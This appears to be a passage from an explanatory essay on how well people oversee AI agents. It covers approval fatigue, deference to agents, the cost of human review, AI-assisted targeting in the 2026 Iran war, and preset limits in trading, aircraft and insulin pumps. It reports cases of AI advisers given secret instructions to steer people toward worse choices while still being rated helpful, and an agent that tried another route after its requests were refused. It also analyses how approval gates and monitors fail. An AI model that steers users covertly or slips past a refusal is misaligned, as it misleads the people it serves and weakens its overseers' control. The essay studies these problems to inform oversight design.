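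The third group's result is some evidence against the view that people judge better in advance. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up, and then they approved most of the overreaching actions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about firm rules, because these participants made few of them. A company's policy writers have more time and may be more willing to make firm rules.

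This group also saw fewer requests than the people who ruled on everything, about 11 each instead of 18, but approved a larger share of the overreach. The designs differed in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of requests. But it does not support the hope that people will read carefully when they have less to read.

### Review over months

Many reviewers see the same agent's work for months, much longer than the hour or two of a laboratory session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth.

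Reviewers may have approved more agent-written code because they grew careless or because the code improved. Yu and colleagues favour habituation but had no direct measure of quality. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, which rules out a general softening among reviewers but would also be expected if only the agents had improved. Their better evidence is that approval was much more closely related to a reviewer's own experience than to the date. If better code were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. Even so, experienced reviewers may have approved more because they had learned which tasks to give an agent.

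*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. One interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent try another route and could not tell whether it was still staying within the boundary, so catching an error may not be enough to stop it.

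*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, including a few of those 80, the request did not reveal what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Incident reports leave out the occasions when review worked, so they can't show how often people catch errors. They do show that careful reading would not always have been enough, because some requests did not include the dangerous part.

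### Mistakes that look like good work

Some errors appear only in the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. The first group needed to know which test to run, so more attention alone would not have helped them.

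Expertise seems to help people catch errors, though it slows them down. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on the same data-science assessment, which a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but left some of the assessment unfinished. With only 20 participants, the study gives better evidence that this trade-off exists than of how large it is.

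An adviser with a hidden aim is even harder to catch. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people made everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each choice had one best option and three worse ones, and some of the AI advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse one. Those advisers raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. More than three-quarters of the people they misled, or tried to mislead, still called them helpful. A system that relies on users to report bad advice would have received few complaints.

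### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Many decisions have no best option, which makes it less clear what oversight of them should achieve. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a programme or treatment. The analysts worked with Claude Code to assess an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end it.

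As they worked, the analysts had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They did not know that a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. Analysts chose it 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

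This trial measures deference and does not measure how often people catch errors. An analyst who accepted yield per hectare had not missed an error, because it was a reasonable measure, and deferring to a competent colleague can be sensible when the options are close. But the result matters a great deal to the strict view, which values a human decision partly because a person has exercised judgment. An approver could catch every outright mistake and still let the agent decide everything that is open to argument, and the signature in the audit record would look the same as if the approver had judged those questions independently.

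KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, gives some detail behind the 86%. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Yet the four flips for the choices of method were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. That analysis was exploratory, but it fits the worry that whoever steers the intermediate steps largely determines the outcome.

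The setting was artificial in that the agent was instructed to take a side, the data were synthetic and the analysts were new to farming. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But agents without such instructions also have preferences. When the researchers ran one with no assigned side, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If a whole profession used that agent, its studies could agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

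The analysts who used AI deferred to it, but their work had fewer serious flaws. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The group without AI had only 11 members, so 55% is six analyses. Even so, a manager might prefer sound work that leans toward the agent's view to independent work with a serious mistake.

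### What earlier research found

Psychologists documented most of these weaknesses long before AI agents existed. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed roughly one in six of these in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

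Lisanne Bainbridge argued in the 1983 paper "Ironies of automation" that automation leaves plant operators poorly prepared for the failures they are there to handle. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and they lose the skill to take over because they no longer practise it.

Automation can also make people miss events they would otherwise notice. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants with a computer aid responded to only 59% of the events that the aid failed to announce. Participants without the aid, who knew they had to watch the instruments themselves, responded to 97%. Experience does not reliably protect people. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six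 most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. It also describes a study of estate agents whose valuations followed a manipulated asking price as closely as students' did. Unlike the students, who admitted the influence, the agents largely denied it, much as few of the 50 analysts mentioned Claude Code.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. This may help explain why Yan's participants, who faced overreach in seven of 18 actions, did so much better than Anthropic's testers, who faced a single dangerous command.

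People who notice a problem still need time to take control and correct it, as research on automated driving shows. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took over 20. In an earlier simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back control.

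*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. It proposes measuring the time until a person acknowledges an alert separately from the time until they have competent control, and counting the agent's actions in between. An agent that acts every two seconds would take 20 more actions during a 40-second gap. Unlike a driver, who can see the road, someone who takes over from an agent may first have to work out what it was trying to do and how far it had got.

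### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from Bainbridge's irony. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents, but the new argument applies to agents that do have human oversight. A good overseer needs attention, knowledge of the field and a current picture of what the agent is doing, and working with agents gives people less practice at all three. The paper concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the more people oversee, the worse they become at it.

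The paper's argument combines processes that take anywhere from a single session to years, and the evidence for them is uneven. Anthropic's testers did worse as a session went on, which fits loss of attention. The drift among Yu's code reviewers fits a habit that forms over months, but better code could also explain it. For the loss of skill over years, the paper relies largely on research into other uses of automation, including a small study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This research doesn't show that experienced supervisors of agents catch fewer errors than they once did, and the paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Gradual decline also can't explain the 83% of dangerous commands that testers approved near the start of a session.

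Mitchell and colleagues respond to the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already running. This is a fair account of why overseeing an agent is harder, but people could still adapt, especially if the task itself changes.

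Existing evidence can help test some of the many proposed changes to the task, such as having people record their own view before they see the agent's. In the analyst trial, the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, so this would have changed the usual order. But it might not have changed many outcomes, because 60% of analysts who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. A written view may be harder to abandon than a passing remark, and it would at least leave a record of the change of mind.

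Breaks and rotation address fatigue, so at best they would keep reviewers at their early-session level, which was 17% for Anthropic's testers. That is more than three times the late-session level but still far too low for a dangerous command.

The paper also suggests watching for signs of inattention, such as a falling review time, but this measure could mislead. The code reviewers' median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the code sat in a queue, while their comments became fewer. By this measure, they would have appeared to be taking more care. As Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, and people may adjust their work to score well on the measure.

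Planting known errors is a more promising remedy because it measures the catch rate directly. Airport security has long inserted images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of real bags. When a reviewer misses a planted error, the company can respond with a break, a change of reviewer or more training. Planted errors may also improve attention by making errors less rare, though reviewers could learn to recognise them and still miss real errors.

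Other proposals would change who reviews the work. People who benefit from an approval should not give it, and reviewers should not have targets that reward speed. Most users of coding agents don't meet the first condition, because they approve steps in their own work and want it finished. Separating the roles seems sensible on general grounds, but it requires a second person who understands the work and has time to follow it.

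### What people are asked to review

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. This gap is the main evidence against a general decline in attention, because people who had stopped reading altogether would accept both. It suggests that approvers still engage with questions they recognise as theirs to decide.

A rejection rate is not a catch rate, however. It depends on how many requests are harmful in the first place:

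share rejected = harmful share × catch rate + harmless share × false-stop rate

An approver's overall rejection rate doesn't show whether they catch harmful commands. Suppose that 1% of commands are harmful. An approver who catches all of them and also refuses 2% of the harmless ones rejects about 3% overall, as does an approver who catches none and refuses 3% of the harmless ones. The analyst trial also raises a doubt about how well people review plans, since plans contain choices of method. People may argue with an agent about its plan and still choose between options as the agent framed them.

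*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, observes that in current products the most informative displays, such as a list of changes or an outline of a plan, tend to accompany the rarest kinds of request. The most common requests usually show only a command. Many of these can be eliminated, and the survey cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts save time, but most of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had gone down.

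People can do well with an agent's help when the question is narrow and the evidence is at hand. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails reported as fraudulent by ordering the queue and explaining its verdicts. The analysts who used it gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate than a control group's, and they found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. Microsoft was testing its own product. The trial compared analysts who had the agent's help with analysts who did not, so it does not show how often they would have noticed that the agent was wrong.

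### An experiment that would settle more of the question

A better test would follow people through several weeks of their own work on projects they care about. The experimenters would plant harmful proposals at random moments and at a realistically low rate, and the system would block each one before it took effect. Some proposals would look dangerous and others like good work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends planted proposals of this kind as evidence that human approval works.

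Reviewers would be randomly assigned to review bare commands, commands with their consequences spelled out, whole plans or finished results. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses a small version of this design, with 80 volunteers who made 960 decisions across four interfaces. Two of the interfaces contain identical facts but organise them differently, so a difference between those two groups would point to the organisation and not to extra information. The larger test should also separate these two effects. It should apply preset rules and an automated reviewer to the same proposals for comparison, and count false stops in every group.

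An experiment large enough to tell a 15% catch rate from a 25% one is feasible, requiring about 250 planted proposals per group. If each reviewer handles 50 requests a day and one in 200 is planted, each will see five planted proposals in 20 working days, so a group needs at least 50 people for a month. In practice it would need somewhat more, because decisions made by the same person are similar. To study supervision, the experimenters would also have to record whether the reviewer intervened while the action could still be undone.

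If people often caught errors in plans but rarely in commands, that would favour supervision over frequent approval gates. If spelling out the consequences made people reliable on single actions, supporters of the strict view would have a practical answer to Anthropic's result. If people did badly with every format, companies would have to rely more on limits and automated reviewers for routine work. The case for also keeping a person behind the automated reviewer would depend on how many of its misses that person catches. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught six out of 116.

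## What waiting for a person costs and what review buys

Whether a reviewer is worth paying depends on how often the loop's actions are harmful and how expensive the errors are, as well as on how many errors the reviewer catches. Even a reviewer who misses most errors can be worth paying if the errors are expensive enough. To judge this, a company needs rough figures for how often the loop acts, how long a review takes and what a mistake costs.

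### How many reviewers a loop needs

The number of people who must be reviewing at any moment is

reviewers = actions per second × seconds per review

A loop that makes ten decisions a second needs 200 reviewers working at once if each decision takes 20 seconds to review. A company could reach that rate with 1,000 agents that each propose an action every 100 seconds, and TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. Filling 200 seats around the clock would take about 840 people on 40-hour weeks. At $60 an hour, they would cost about $105 million a year.

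With only 150 reviewers, the company could clear 7.5 actions a second, and the queue would grow by 9,000 an hour. An action arriving after one hour would wait 20 minutes, and one arriving after a day would wait eight hours. Even 200 reviewers could only keep pace with new actions, so they could never clear the backlog from a sudden burst. Sending only 1% of the actions to review would reduce the number of reviewers needed to two, if the company picks the right 1%.

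### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an action is worth the money if

chance of harm × catch rate × size of harm > cost of waiting + cost of the reviewer + cost of false stops

Suppose, with invented figures, that one action in 1,000 would do $10,000 of harm. The expected harm is then $10 per action, and a perfect reviewer would prevent all of it. Having a person review each action for 20 seconds at $60 an hour costs $0.33 per action. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

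| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harm prevented per action | Cost of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average | 13.6% | $1.36 | $0.33 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.50 | $0.33 |
| Auto mode | 89% | $8.90 | A few extra tokens |

Even the tired reviewer saves 17 cents more than the review costs, before counting waiting and false stops. If a $60-an-hour project stands still while a request waits, each minute costs $1. That cancels the average reviewer's surplus of $1.03 after about a minute and the tired reviewer's after ten seconds. False stops add about 10 cents per action if the reviewer refuses 2% of harmless actions and each refusal costs $5 to sort out.

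The result is also sensitive to the chance of harm. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the average reviewer prevents 14 cents of harm for 33 cents of work. It could still be worth paying the same person to review only the riskiest tenth of the actions.

Human review adds less when an automated reviewer has already checked the action. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught six dangerous commands that auto mode missed, out of 1,053. At that rate, the human check prevents under six cents of harm per action, and it would be worth its cost only if each harmful action cost more than about $58,000. Because six is a small count, the threshold could plausibly be between $27,000 and $160,000. Across that range, the calculation favours reserving human review for actions where harm would be expensive.

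### What the sum leaves out

The value of review can depend mostly on rare disasters. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of doing $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1,000, and a reviewer who catches 5% of such disasters saves an average of $50 per action. If the chance is one in a billion, the same reviewer saves five cents. A company that has never had such a disaster can't tell from its own records which of these chances it faces. It may also be unable to survive the loss, in which case an average over many actions is the wrong measure.

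Some or all of the harm may fall on people other than the company. Suppose that customers bear $8,000 of the $10,000 and the company bears only $2,000. The average reviewer then prevents only 27 cents of harm to the company, which is less than the reviewer's wage. The company therefore saves money by dropping the review, even though it prevents $1.36 of harm in total. Liability law can correct this by making the company pay for the harm to customers as well.

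Nor does the sum put a price on having someone answerable, though a signature given after three seconds of attention provides little of that.

### Evidence on what speed is worth

Anthropic says that, among its business customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more proposed code changes, but it doesn't explain how it got the figure. Productive developers may be quicker to adopt the feature, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality. Taken at face value, the figure gives a rough price for approvals. If a $60-an-hour developer had been answering 30 prompts an hour, and the prompts accounted for the whole difference, each prompt cost 50 cents in lost output. In the invented example, a tired reviewer prevents the same amount of loss per prompt, and an average reviewer prevents much more.

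In cyber defence, the time available for human approval depends on how fast the attacker moves. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder gaining access to one machine and moving to another. The average for criminal intrusions fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest intruder took 27 seconds. If an analyst takes ten minutes to approve an agent's request to disconnect an infected computer, the approval may still come before an average intruder has spread, but far too late for the fastest.

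CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in speed because it sells rapid response. Approval is often a small part of the delay. In the intrusions that Mandiant, another security company, investigated in 2024, the attackers had typically been inside for 11 days before anyone noticed. Once an intrusion is detected, there is a good case for letting the agent act before a person reviews the decision. If it disconnects an office computer by mistake, the computer is easy to reconnect and an employee loses part of an afternoon. The case is weaker for a computer that runs a hospital ward.

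Speed can also protect people without giving a machine any authority to use force. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with cutting the time for threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew that receives a false warning may take a needless detour. Waiting for a person to approve each warning would put the crew at risk for little benefit.

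### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Palantir's Maven Smart System software helped them do this. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to do it.

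Officially, a person still approved every strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026).

There is plenty of evidence that Maven is fast, but the figures cited here don't include the number of wrong targets. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that such systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a 20-person Army team using Maven had earlier done work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

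They also measure activity, and people disagree about what that activity achieved. Cooper said US forces had met their military objectives in under 40 days, but O'Connor found that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory".

On the first day, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. President Trump at first suggested that Iran might be responsible. By March 11, a preliminary US military investigation had attributed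 the strike to the United States, The New York Times (2026) reported. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, and officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

Most accounts agree about the old data but differ on AI's role. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which relies on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, reports that the base was on a target list people had compiled over decades. It also reports that analysts missed both the changes in satellite images and public information about the school. AI might have prevented the error, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

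Bloomberg's later investigation, which EconoTimes summarises, gives Maven a larger role. Its sources said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then recommended it for attack, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision.

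Other reports describe checks that failed or never took place. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note went unseen because military systems did not share information. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date, which two sources attributed to "expediency". The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg found that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. ProPublica reported that Central Command had cut its ten-person civilian-harm team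 to one, though it refilled a handful of the posts for the campaign.

These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, but they are mostly compatible. Maven could have recommended the school because people had left it on the list, and commanders could have approved it because they were in a hurry. If so, the final human decision did not help, because the people making it lacked or did not use the information that would have changed it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the military failed to take all feasible precautions. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

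More review was probably feasible. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would have occupied about 42 people for 24 hours, and much of that work could have been done before the war. Delay does have a military disadvantage, since people and equipment can leave a base once an attack begins, but the building could not move. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

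### Buying time without stopping the loop

When nobody can review each action in time, a company can still limit how quickly harm builds up so that someone has time to step in.

With delayed commitment, the loop decides at once but its action takes effect later. Some email programs hold a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send". The restocking agent could put its orders in a queue that goes to suppliers at five each afternoon, and carry on planning in the meantime. Because the delay comes before the effect, this works even for actions that nobody can undo. It stops only the errors that someone or something detects during the delay, and it doesn't work when the action must take effect immediately, as in intercepting a missile.

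Staged release applies a change to a few cases first. A software company might send an update to 1% of its customers, watch for trouble and send it to the rest if none appears. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. The company then promised to stage such releases. Staging limits harm that appears quickly and often. A defect that affects one customer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of showing up among the first 10,000, and a defect that takes a month to appear will pass any stage shorter than that.

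A rate limit caps how fast a loop can act. If the restocking agent may place only two €5,000 orders an hour, a manager who takes 20 minutes to notice a fault loses at most €10,000, compared with €100,000 at one order a minute. The limit reduces harm that builds up over many actions, but it does not prevent a single disastrous one. It can also do harm in an emergency. A security agent limited to ten disconnections an hour would be little help if 500 computers were infected.

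Stock exchanges use trading halts, which stop transactions while the trading programs keep taking in data. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts US share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day, and a 20% fall ends trading until the next day. After the flash crash of 2010, regulators added five-minute pauses for single stocks. A halt gives people time to find out whether a fall reflects real news or programs reacting to one another. It does not reverse completed trades or prevent losses that have a real cause, and people who urgently need to sell can't do so until it ends. Traders who expect a halt can also rush to sell before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them after four trading days, two of which the halts had cut short.

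Reviewing a sample of actions afterward does not delay the loop. A loop that acts ten times a second takes 864,000 actions a day, and one person could review one in 1,000 of them in under five hours. If the loop makes the same mistake in 1% of its actions, each day's sample will contain about nine examples. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of mistakes would have about a 69% chance of noticing at least one, if the misses are independent. By then, the loop would have made the mistake more than 8,000 times. Sampling therefore suits small, repeated errors whose effects a company can correct or compensate for.

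Every grave error needs a review afterwards, because the same fault may cause another. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The US military normally reviews a notable strike in three stages. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, a full analysis of the intelligence, for the Minab strike, although US forces were still striking Iran. A US official replied that a separate investigation had taken its place.

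## How preset limits have held in markets, aircraft, medicine and software

When a loop acts too fast for anyone to review each action, its preset limits have to work without that review. Stockbrokers, air forces and makers of insulin pumps have relied on such limits for years, and their use is documented in test results, trial data and accident findings. The record for AI agents is shorter and consists mostly of reports from people whose data an agent deleted.

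### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges until the customer had all the shares. On August 1, the router kept sending orders after customers had all their shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions.

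The fault came from Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. The seven updated servers handled orders correctly, but the same kind of orders set off Power Peg on the eighth. Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but this did not reveal the fault because the trading programme the code was meant for did not open until August 1.

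Knight did have limits. One kept the price of each order within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Another capped the account where unexplained trades collected at $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit within the first second. If the loss grew in proportion to the positions, an automatic stop at the limit would have held it to about $140,000.

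Supervision also failed. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw the positions grow, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

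The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident, the market access rule, in November 2010, when brokers were routing orders in milliseconds or even microseconds. The rule requires automatic checks before an order reaches an exchange. According to SEC staff guidance, these checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders whose price or size looks wrong. The SEC also requires the broker to keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive" control, so it cannot leave them to the customers who use its connection.

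Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

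Limits of this kind partly worked in a later British case. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's automatic limits blocked $255 billion. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had also received a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. The automatic block did not depend on anyone's attention, but the bank had set it so loosely that more than 3,000 times the intended amount reached the algorithm.

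### Taking control of an aircraft for a few seconds

A tight turn in a fighter jet can drain the blood from the pilot's brain. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who passed out this way in an F-16 and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft automatically rolled upright, climbed and levelled off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the ground. When the path comes too close to the terrain, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. Requiring the pilot's approval first would be useless, since the pilot may be unconscious.

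Earlier systems only sounded a warning. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that pilots quickly tuned out such warnings or disabled the system because of its false alarms.

The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked doing no harm first, keeping out of the pilot's way second and preventing a collision third. Preventing a collision came last because pilots can switch the system off, and it protects nobody when it is off. To find out how late it should act, test pilots flew toward terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort and rated their anxiety. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that this produced a "nuisance budget", the time between the point at which a takeover would no longer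 annoy the pilot and the last point at which it would still work. In their interviews with 15 test pilots, the lack of false alarms was the main reason for trusting the system.

Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, or higher if the tests did not resemble real emergencies. In service, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from its co-developer Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations have an interest in a high count, but cockpit recordings make a save fairly easy to recognise. Neither reports how many crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such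 crashes appears to rest on past accidents, since Lyons and colleagues describe a design goal of preventing up to 98% of historical incidents.

Early on, the developers let the pilot override the system at any moment. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, NASA's Mark Skoog said the developers changed their minds after tests, because an override lasting 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of altitude. The version in service still has an override function. People overseeing slower loops can usually intervene without making things worse, but here a mistaken touch of the controls can use up the whole safety margin.

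The same idea has worked less well so far in light aircraft. Hook and colleagues tested a NASA system adjusted for the Cessna 172, a small propeller plane, and found that it prevented 98.5% of collisions across more than 60,000 simulated conditions. They then ran 8,241 recorded flight segments through it and found that it would have taken control from the pilot at least once in 34% of them, and about twice per flight hour overall. A few of these activations may have been justified, and errors in the recorded positions caused others. But most happened near runways, often while pilots were practising landings, when a sudden climb could itself be dangerous.

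The system already ignored the ground inside rectangles around known runways. In one month of data, this reduced the share of flights with an activation from 60% to 34%. Aircraft just outside a rectangle still activated the system, as did aircraft using unlisted airfields. An aircraft's distance from the ground is easy to measure, but it does not show whether the aircraft is landing or about to crash.

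Limits in aviation have also failed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the MCAS system pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser by no more than 2.5 degrees at a time, but it relied on a single sensor and could act again after the pilots had corrected it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The system limited each movement but not their total, like a restocking agent with a cap on each order but no weekly budget. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a steep angle, and leaves the pilots enough control to counteract it.

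### Insulin while the user sleeps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too large a dose can leave them unconscious within hours, and too little can also become life-threatening. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, an algorithm predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the dose. Although this is slow for a computer, users cannot check the doses while they are asleep.

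Tandem's Control-IQ, one of the most widely used insulin-dosing algorithms, has several limits. It predicts glucose half an hour ahead, increases background insulin if the prediction is high, and reduces or stops it if the prediction is low. It can also add a correction dose of up to six units, at most once an hour. Each correction is only 60% of the dose calculated with the standard formula, so an error in the prediction does less harm. If the pump delivers half of the user's estimated daily insulin within two hours, it alerts the user and pauses delivery for at least five minutes. If it gets no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it returns to a background rate the user and their doctor chose beforehand.

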